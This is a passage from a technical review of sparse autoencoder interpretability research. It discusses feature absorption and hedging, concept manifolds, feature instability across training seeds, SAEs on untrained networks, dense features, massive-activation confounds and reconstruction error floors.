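|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feature | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ | 1 | $1-\delta$ |
| Specific feature | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ | 0 | 1 |

For "short", the decoder adds $(1-\delta)g$ to $s + \delta g$ and gets $g + s$, which is exactly right for any $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore can't favour one value over another. But the total activity on "short" is $2-\delta$. If a share $p$ of tokens have both concepts and a share $q$ have only the general one, the average activity is

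$$p(2-\delta) + q$$

This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general feature does not fire on "short". With the general concept on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25. The reduction is smaller if the penalty also counts the length of each decoder direction, as in the loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet, because the absorbing direction is longer. Absorption then lowers the penalty on "short" from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

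In a toy model where the strength of the general concept varied, absorption was partial. The general feature had an activity of 0.22 when both concepts were at full strength, and 0 when the general concept dropped to three-quarters strength. Some exceptions may therefore appear as unusually weak activity instead of no activity, which could mislead an explainer that is given the feature's whole range of activity.

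Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, but adjusting size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

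A feature with a single exception is easy to describe briefly and accurately, as in "words that start with S, except 'short'". A feature with forty exceptions is harder to describe, like the invented colour-word feature that did not activate on wines and football teams. In both cases, standard tests may not detect a description that omits the exceptions, as they may miss other descriptions that are too broad.

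This fault can be hard to see when features are described one at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, one of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues found that feature 13143 was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". Each feature had a description that fitted its examples. The expert had to read the two sets of examples side by side to see that the first feature covered words starting with "sta" except "state". The pair looks like absorption, though the expert judged it only from examples, not from how the features affect the model.

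Such pairs seemed rare. In their final labels, the three experts placed only 57, 18 and 42 of the 16,384 features in this category. The true number is probably higher, because those labels included only 23% to 44% of the features that one of the researchers later placed there. By default, the system also offered the experts only pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. Absorption may often involve less similar directions, since the "short" feature had a similarity of 0.12 with the S direction.

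### Hedging

A small dictionary may have room for only one of two related concepts, and the feature for that concept then picks up part of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error.

Suppose a dictionary has one feature left for a general concept $g$ and a specific concept $s$ that never occurs without $g$. The general concept occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with $s$ on 10%. The feature's encoder and decoder use the same unit vector.

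| Feature's direction | Squared error on $g$ alone | Squared error on $g+s$ | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| $0.96g + 0.29s$ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The mixed direction does slightly worse on the common case and much better on the rare one, so it has the lower average error. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed feature isn't active on any more tokens than the pure one. If $s$ also occurs alone, the mixed feature responds weakly to it. If the two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature includes a negative amount of $s$.

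To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training it, and compared it with a copy trained for just as long without them. If the old features had contained parts of the missing concepts, their directions should have shifted once those concepts had their own features. They shifted by more than chance at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, though much less in the larger ones. In one case, a new feature tracked links to CSS files, which style web pages. The old feature that changed most tracked "rel", the HTML attribute used in those links.

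Absorption and hedging therefore pull in opposite directions:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded by | Sparsity | Lower reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Where the second concept is | In its own feature | Not in the dictionary |
| Likely fault in a simple description | The feature is silent on cases that fit | The feature also responds to something related |

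Changing the dictionary size mostly replaces one fault with the other. Real dictionaries can have both faults, since even very large ones seem to leave out some concepts.

### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts have many ordered values, which models can arrange along a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) used SAEs to search for such structures in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles for calculations such as counting forward a number of days from Monday.

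A circle needs at least two dimensions, but each SAE feature has only one direction, so the dictionary has to cover the circle with several features. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, with 1 January at angle zero:

$$x = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

A dictionary covers the circle of dates with eight feature directions, 45 degrees apart, and keeps only the feature with the highest score. That feature's activity is $\cos(\theta-\theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle of its direction. The reconstruction misses only 5% of the squared length on average. Four features, pointing in the positive and negative directions of the two axes, would reconstruct every date perfectly, but most dates would need two of them. Training for sparsity may therefore favour the eight-feature dictionary.

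Each of the eight features covers about 46 days. One is active from roughly 23 January to 10 March. The label "February" covers about 61% of those days, and "winter" covers about 80% but also includes more than 50 days on which the feature is inactive. "From late January to early March" would work, but an explainer given a few snippets about Valentine's Day and ski holidays might not produce it. The boundaries are also arbitrary, because rotating all eight directions by 10 degrees would give an equally good dictionary with different dates. Together, the eight features are easy to describe as "time of year".

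When a dictionary divides a surface, such as the range of colours, into features, the boundaries between them may not match any distinction that people make. A feature could then resist description even though people have a word for the whole concept. Retraining the SAE could help reveal this, because the features would change while the surface stayed the same.

The days of the week may not be a good example of the problem, however. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also tried prompts with 22 clock times to see whether the space between two days represented the time of day. The time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about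 as much as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, a dictionary with one feature per day divides this circle in the right places, and "Monday" is a good description. Moving the activation at a late layer changed the output more smoothly, but they think this is because late layers represent the upcoming output rather than the day itself.

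In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the line so far and represents this number along a curve. A family of SAE features divides the curve into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, the brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then twist the curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left in the line.

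An explainer would find such a feature hard to describe. The tokens that activate it are a similar distance from the start of the line but probably have no topic or spelling in common, and a snippet that begins mid-line doesn't show that distance. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that automatic descriptions in open models often miss the counting role of features whose activity rises and then falls as the position in the line increases.

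### Whether dictionaries keep a curve together

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curve or surface. In "capture", a small fixed group of features is active for every value, like the four date features. In "shattering", different features cover different parts and are rarely active together, like the eight features. In "dilution", many features with overlapping ranges represent the curve or surface together, and no small group of them is enough.

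The first test used artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes present at a time. SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when they had about four active features. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them. In a real model, the number of concepts per token is unknown, so researchers can't simply set the number of active features to match it.

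The team then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as temperature, colour and year, they selected features one at a time to see how many it took to rebuild each curve. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of features that would have been enough if the dictionaries had captured the curves. The dictionaries had preserved the shapes, but in a diluted form. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a concept well without dividing it sensibly.

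Some features for years were stranger than the pieces of the date circle. In most of the dictionaries, some tracked the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A good description of one last-digit feature would be "years ending in 7", but an explainer shown only 1987 and 1997 might write "the late twentieth century". Bhalla and colleagues argue that anyone who inspects such features in isolation may find no meaning or invent a false one. They also suggest that curves partly explain why SAEs trained from different random starting points find different features, since many sets of features can cover the same curve equally well.

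### Features that disappear when an adjective is added

A feature for shovels should presumably stay active when the shovel is yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with pairs of sentences like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They recorded which features were active on the noun without adjectives, then added one to five adjectives, using 200 nouns and models from GPT-2 to Gemma 3 27B. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features were no longer active. The losses grew with each adjective and were often larger in later layers.

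Some of this loss may be harmless. A feature for nouns directly after "a" should become inactive when an adjective comes between them, and the first adjective did usually cause the largest loss. TopK SAEs also have to drop a feature whenever a new one enters the code, but the losses occurred in other types of SAE too.

Absorption could explain part of the loss if a feature for yellow objects replaced a more general one. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features in much the same way, so Bolik and colleagues doubt it is the main cause. They also considered interference, in which the directions of newly active features partly cancel older ones. Adding random feature directions to the activation caused similar losses in some layers but didn't reproduce the pattern across layers and models. In most of the Gemma SAEs, many of the lost features were near their threshold rather than strongly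 suppressed, so a small change in the activation could have turned them off.

Bolik and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini describe and score up to 100 features per group at several layers. The lost features tended to have slightly lower average scores than the surviving ones, but the difference was often within the error bars. This is weak evidence and doesn't establish that instability causes poor descriptions. The features may depend on context in ways that the descriptions miss. The losses are still a practical problem for an explainer, because the description "shovels" may fit every example the explainer is given and still fail on a yellow shovel.

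### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. The first 128 features might have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, and so on. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

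$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $\beta_m$ is 1 in the original method, though some versions add a sparsity penalty at each size. If "starts with S" is among the first 128 features and "short" isn't, the smallest reconstruction would be worse if "starts with S" did not fire on "short". Training therefore pushes the general feature to cover every case.

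But hedging is also worst in the smallest dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and they proposed adjusting $\beta_m$ to balance the two. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary almost cancelled the two faults. In Gemma-2-2B, they gave each dictionary three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including one of how well a few features can identify a known concept. Higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, for reasons they couldn't explain. They don't expect any single setting to remove both faults.

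*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that nested dictionaries get the best or nearly the best results on several such tests, but notes that they don't guarantee the same useful features in every training run. Nested dictionaries also don't solve the problem of curves. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among the five types they trained, and their results put current SAEs as a whole in the diluted regime.

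### Describing groups of features

If a concept is spread over many features, researchers can look for the whole group and describe that instead. Bhalla and colleagues do this by modelling which features tend to be active together. Each feature $i$ gets a value $u_i$, which is 1 if it is active on a token and −1 if it isn't, and the logarithm of the probability of a pattern of activity $u$ is

$$\log p(u) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,u_i u_j$$

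$h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the link between features $i$ and $j$ after taking the others into account. $J_{ij}$ is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Positive and negative values both count as signs of a group, because some features in the same group, such as the eight date features, would never be active at the same time.

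In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly. So did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is, but similarity between the features' directions did not. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues hadn't been looking for, which tracks how much measurement error and imprecision scientific text describes. They call the method a workaround because features that respond to several concepts blur the links.

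These studies offer little evidence that either remedy improves descriptions. The tests of nested dictionaries mostly measured how well features could be used to detect or remove known concepts. Bhalla and colleagues checked whether their groups of features recovered recognisable structures, not whether a description predicted the features' activity.

A group description can also be accurate without predicting when any particular feature will be active. "Time of year" predicts when one of the eight date features will be active, but not which one. A useful description would also need to give each feature's place in the group, such as "time of year, centred on mid-February". An explainer could write that only if it had information about the other seven.

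## Whether a poorly described feature belongs to the model

An SAE will divide any set of activations into features, even pure noise. A feature that nobody can describe may therefore correspond to nothing the model uses, in which case the four-premise argument for a nameless concept fails. Researchers can check by retraining the SAE, training SAEs on untrained networks, or changing the feature and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. All of these checks can mislead. Ranking features by how much removing them damages performance can even place badly described artefacts near the top.

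### Retraining with a different random seed

SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. A feature that reflects something in the model should presumably reappear when training starts from another seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that most features do not reappear.

They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They then matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which here finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity between directions. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Chance would almost never produce such a match, because in 768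 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

These percentages depend heavily on the setup. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reported 71% for Pythia 1.4B, 29% for Pythia 2.8B and about 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the Pythia 2.8B SAEs on a collection of instructions instead of text the model had written lowered the share from 29% to 13%. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. Because so many features fail to return, that failure alone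 is weak evidence about any one feature.

Features that don't reappear in other training runs tend to have worse descriptions. In the Pythia SAEs, the average detection score was 0.72, and features that appeared in more of the nine runs scored higher. But some features without a counterpart had excellent descriptions. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, though its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

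Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reliably each feature returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2, and for each feature $i$ in one of them computed

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the *k*-th of the other SAEs has any feature whose decoder direction is similar enough, and 0 otherwise. The average feature returned in about 75% of the runs. About half were "stable", returning in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were "unstable", returning in at most 5%. With longer training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at around 8%.

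Perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones, though individual scores are rough because each feature had only 14 test snippets. Among features that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and in 11% of descriptions of stable features. GPT-5 predicted whether a feature was stable from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

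Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They chose this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

The directions of unstable features are concentrated in a part of the activation space that stays much the same from run to run, which suggests that these features are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial activations, each the sum of eight directions from a list of 100. Eighty of the directions spread through all 32 dimensions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run but found any given feature in the plane only about 25% of the time.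 The runs still agreed on the plane itself clearly better than chance.

The eight time-of-year features could fail to reappear for the same reason. When a feature doesn't reappear, its boundaries are probably arbitrary, but the model may still use the region that contains it.

A feature that reappears when an SAE is retrained isn't necessarily one the model uses. In an SAE trained with the older ReLU method, 0.3% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE of about the same sparsity. The ReLU SAE also explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. The ReLU method penalizes total activity, which leaves fewer equally good solutions, so the same features come back more often whether or not the model uses them.

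Seed dependence probably accounts for only a small part of the poor descriptions, at least in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary, and its average description score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary one.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

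A feature can also return in every run because of regularities in the text, without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much of this an SAE picks up. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions:

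- the model's own weights from before training
- random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input

The experiment also included a control in which descriptions ought to fail. The trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so even a repeated word got a different vector each time. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

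In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got a similar result by randomizing the SAE instead of the language model. They restricted either the features' directions or their patterns of activity to random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well on a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four popular SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

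Random networks can produce describable features because language is already sparse. Most words and topics are absent from most sentences. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, with $z$ recording which ones are present and $\varepsilon$ standing for some noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, even a random one, gives

$$W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The output is still a sum of a few directions with the same coefficients $z$, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "river" in an untrained network. Real layers also apply nonlinear steps, which preserved or even strengthened the sparse structure in toy experiments. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect matters most in real transformers.

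They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $v$. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and showed no such rise, so their features mostly stood for one or a few tokens. A high description score is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept, since "the word 'river'" can score very well without any learning. Heap and colleagues are careful to say that SAEs may still find much more in trained models than in random ones.

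The experiment is harder to interpret for low scores. A poorly described feature in a late layer that is active on many different tokens doesn't look like the typical product of a random network, which is some evidence that it belongs to the model. But the control also produced features, fitted to noise, that were active on many different tokens and had useless descriptions. A feature for a concept that people have no word for could look exactly like them.

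Retraining the SAE with a different seed can help determine whether a poorly described feature belongs to the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions could still score highly, but far fewer features recurred across seeds than with a trained model. It is easier to get a good description score from an untrained network than to get a stable feature from one.

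### The uses of dense features

Features that are active on a large share of tokens are among the hardest to describe, and some researchers have treated them as by-products of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that in Gemma 2 2B such features belong to the model. The paper counts a feature as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

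In their main test, Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by the dense features from the activations of one of the last layers, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. Something in the activations must therefore produce dense features, because the training method alone would have produced them both times. But the test can't show that each dense feature corresponds to a variable in the model. Sun and colleagues point out that SAEs may span the right subspace with the wrong set of directions.

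Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two features, one for each sign. An explainer that examines only one of them at a time sees half of the quantity's range, which makes the quantity harder to identify.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into six classes:

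| Class | What the features track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | Which of the topics in a passage is current | Amplifying them steers the model's writing |
| Nullspace | For some, how uncertain the next prediction is | Removing them changes the uncertainty |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | The tokens they promote or suppress |
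| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Word class predicts their activity fairly well |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Similarity to that direction |

Researchers tested only the context-binding and nullspace features by intervening on the model, and only some of these features had a clear effect.

The nullspace features show that a feature can have a simple description that the usual explainers miss. They lie in a part of the activation that has almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. The text that activates them shows no clear pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly junk that the model rarely saw in training. They affect the prediction indirectly, because the model rescales the activation according to its overall size before predicting. A large component in an otherwise unused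 direction therefore shrinks everything else and changes how confident the prediction is. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, removing a pair of these features had much less effect. "How uncertain the model is" describes the pair well, but an explainer would need access to the model's predictions to produce that description.

Context-binding features come closer to having no fixed description. In one document, a pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers amplified each feature and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53–80% when they came from other documents.

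Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses these features to keep track of the current topic, whatever it is, though they can't rule out that the features have a general meaning nobody has recognised. If they are right about topic tracking, people can describe what the features do but can't predict from that description alone where they will be active in a new document. The features would then be hard to describe even though they don't represent concepts that lack a name.

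More than half of the dense features remain unexplained. Some may be noisy mixtures of sparser features. To find artefacts quickly, Cho and colleagues propose calling a feature "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens. This seems hasty, because a feature for position or uncertainty could reasonably be active on random text, which also has positions and is hard to predict.

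### Why damage is a poor guide to importance

A common causal test of whether a model relies on a feature sets the feature to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) that this test favours artefacts in many models.

Language models often give a few tokens, such as the first in a text, enormous values in a few dimensions. These massive activations can put 70–99.9% of all the variance in a layer along a single direction. SAEs have to reconstruct that direction accurately, and they can do so in endless ways. Call the direction $v$, and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to it. To rebuild a component of size $a$ along $v$, a dictionary can use two features

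$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

each with activity $a/(2\cos\theta)$. The parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. With an angle of 80 degrees, each feature needs an activity of about 2.9$a$. Removing both leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Removing just one leaves about 8.3$a^2$, because nothing cancels the other feature's large component along $u$. A feature like this does great damage when removed, although $u$ was arbitrary and another seed would have picked a different one.

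Real dictionaries behave similarly. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Four other models showed the same pattern. Adding a penalty on total activity to the GPT-2 SAE raised the share of high-impact features with a counterpart in another run from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

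The most important result on poorly described features comes from Delisle and Tan, who compared descriptions of the 100 most damaging features and 100 random ones from each of eight models. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, first with Qwen2.5-32B as the explainer and Mistral-Small-24B as the scorer, then with the roles reversed. "Corrected" means that the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE.

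| Model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, corrected | Random, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

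In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, the most damaging features had much worse descriptions than randomly chosen features, in some cases no better than chance. Searching these models for nameless concepts by looking for features with a large effect and a bad description would mostly return pieces of one dominant direction, and the pieces would differ for every seed.

This problem affects Gemma 2 2B, the model that Sun and colleagues studied, much less. Its most damaging features usually reappeared across seeds, so the problem gives little reason to doubt the functions the researchers found.

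After the correction, 73–99.5% of the 50 most damaging features returned across seeds in the models that had shown the problem. But the 100 most damaging features still scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 16 comparisons across all eight models. The gap was often small, the test used only one SAE per model, and important features may simply be active more often, which tends to go with lower scores. Even so, low-scoring features in this group are better candidates for nameless concepts than the poorly described features of an ordinary dictionary.

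### Checks to run before calling a feature a concept

Before treating a poorly described feature as part of the model, researchers should check that it reappears in most retrained SAEs, preferably including some trained with a different sparsity method. If it doesn't, they should test the group of features around it before discarding it, since the model may use the region that the group covers.

Researchers could compare a trained model's feature with an untrained network by checking whether any feature in the untrained network's SAE is active on the same tokens. If one is, regularities in the text are enough to explain where the trained model's feature is active. Comparing the features' directions would not work, because random weights give the same word an unrelated direction. For a feature active on very mixed text, the control with random inputs is a useful second comparison.

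The causal test should look for a specific effect. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features at a time. Edits chosen from the 50 most damaging features never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. When the researchers left out features even slightly aligned with the dominant direction, the edits worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. The matching features from an SAE trained with another seed did almost as well.

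A test of transfer between SAEs could be adapted to features without a description. Researchers would separately amplify the feature and its counterpart from another training run, then check whether the model's predictions change in the same way. They wouldn't need to know in advance what the change should be. If both features produce the same effect and random features of similar frequency don't, that would be good evidence that the model uses what the feature represents.

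None of these studies has applied all three checks to a set of poorly described features. A feature could also pass all three and still be badly divided. For example, the invented colour-word feature with its forty exceptions might appear in every run, because sparse training rewards absorption each time. It might have no equivalent in an untrained network, and the model might well rely on it. Researchers would still have to look at the features active on the exceptions to discover that the concept was ordinary.

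## The part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct

All the checks so far start from a feature in the dictionary, so they can't detect a concept that has no feature. Some or all of such a concept would be in the reconstruction error, which is large enough to matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

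### The error floor

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active on each token:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

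The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the FVU even for an infinitely large dictionary. With 128 active features per token, the formula gives an FVU of 0.28 for a million features, 0.23 for 16 million and 0.20 for a billion, compared with a floor of 0.18. Allowing more active features lowers the floor slightly. The formula holds only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

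Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether the error would have a floor. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or some unstructured noise, which SAEs learn extremely slowly. When they tested SAEs on random noise, the error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2's activations. At those rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as large for GPT-2 and 33 million times as large for noise.

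A similar fit for one layer of Gemma 2 9B gives a floor of 0.186. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, cautions that such floors are extrapolated beyond the largest dictionaries in the fit. They don't prove that every method would leave the same error.

In models with massive activations, an SAE can also have a high overall score despite a large error, because reconstructing the dominant direction well is enough to score highly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training cut the remaining error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models tested. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which are used in much of the research on reconstruction error, are hardly affected.

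### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error a simple function of the activation can predict. For each SAE, they fitted the matrix $B$ that best turns an activation $x$ into a prediction of its error:

$$B = \arg\min_{B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert Bx - (x-\hat x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

They call the prediction $Bx$ the linear error and the rest, $x-\hat x-Bx$, the nonlinear error. (The fit also includes a constant offset, omitted here.) Adding the linear error to the reconstruction $\hat x$ gives a better approximation of the activation, and the variance that this still misses is the nonlinear FVU:

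$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat x + Bx\big)$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that $\hat x + Bx$ explains. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and adding the linear error brings this down to 15%, the nonlinear FVU is 0.15.

When a dictionary is missing features, its reconstruction error can be a linear function of the activation. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the dictionary reconstructs the first two perfectly but has no feature with a component along the third. The error is always $(0, 0, x_3)$, where $x_3$ is the third number, so a matrix that copies the third number and sets the others to zero predicts the error exactly. If the encoder instead activates the wrong features, the error depends on which features it activates, and a single matrix usually can't predict the error.

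Engels and colleagues studied 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix that predicts the error vector from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. The predictions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. They explained less for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features per token. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. If the reconstructions were just too short, the two would point in the same direction, so that can't account for the result.

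These percentages are averages over the activation's dimensions, so according to the survey they may differ from the share of the total error that the matrix explains. For example, if one dimension has a variance of 100 and is unpredictable, while another has a variance of 1 and is perfectly predictable, the average is 50% but the matrix explains only 1% of the total.

The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, with lower percentages in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length or the number of active features, did much worse.

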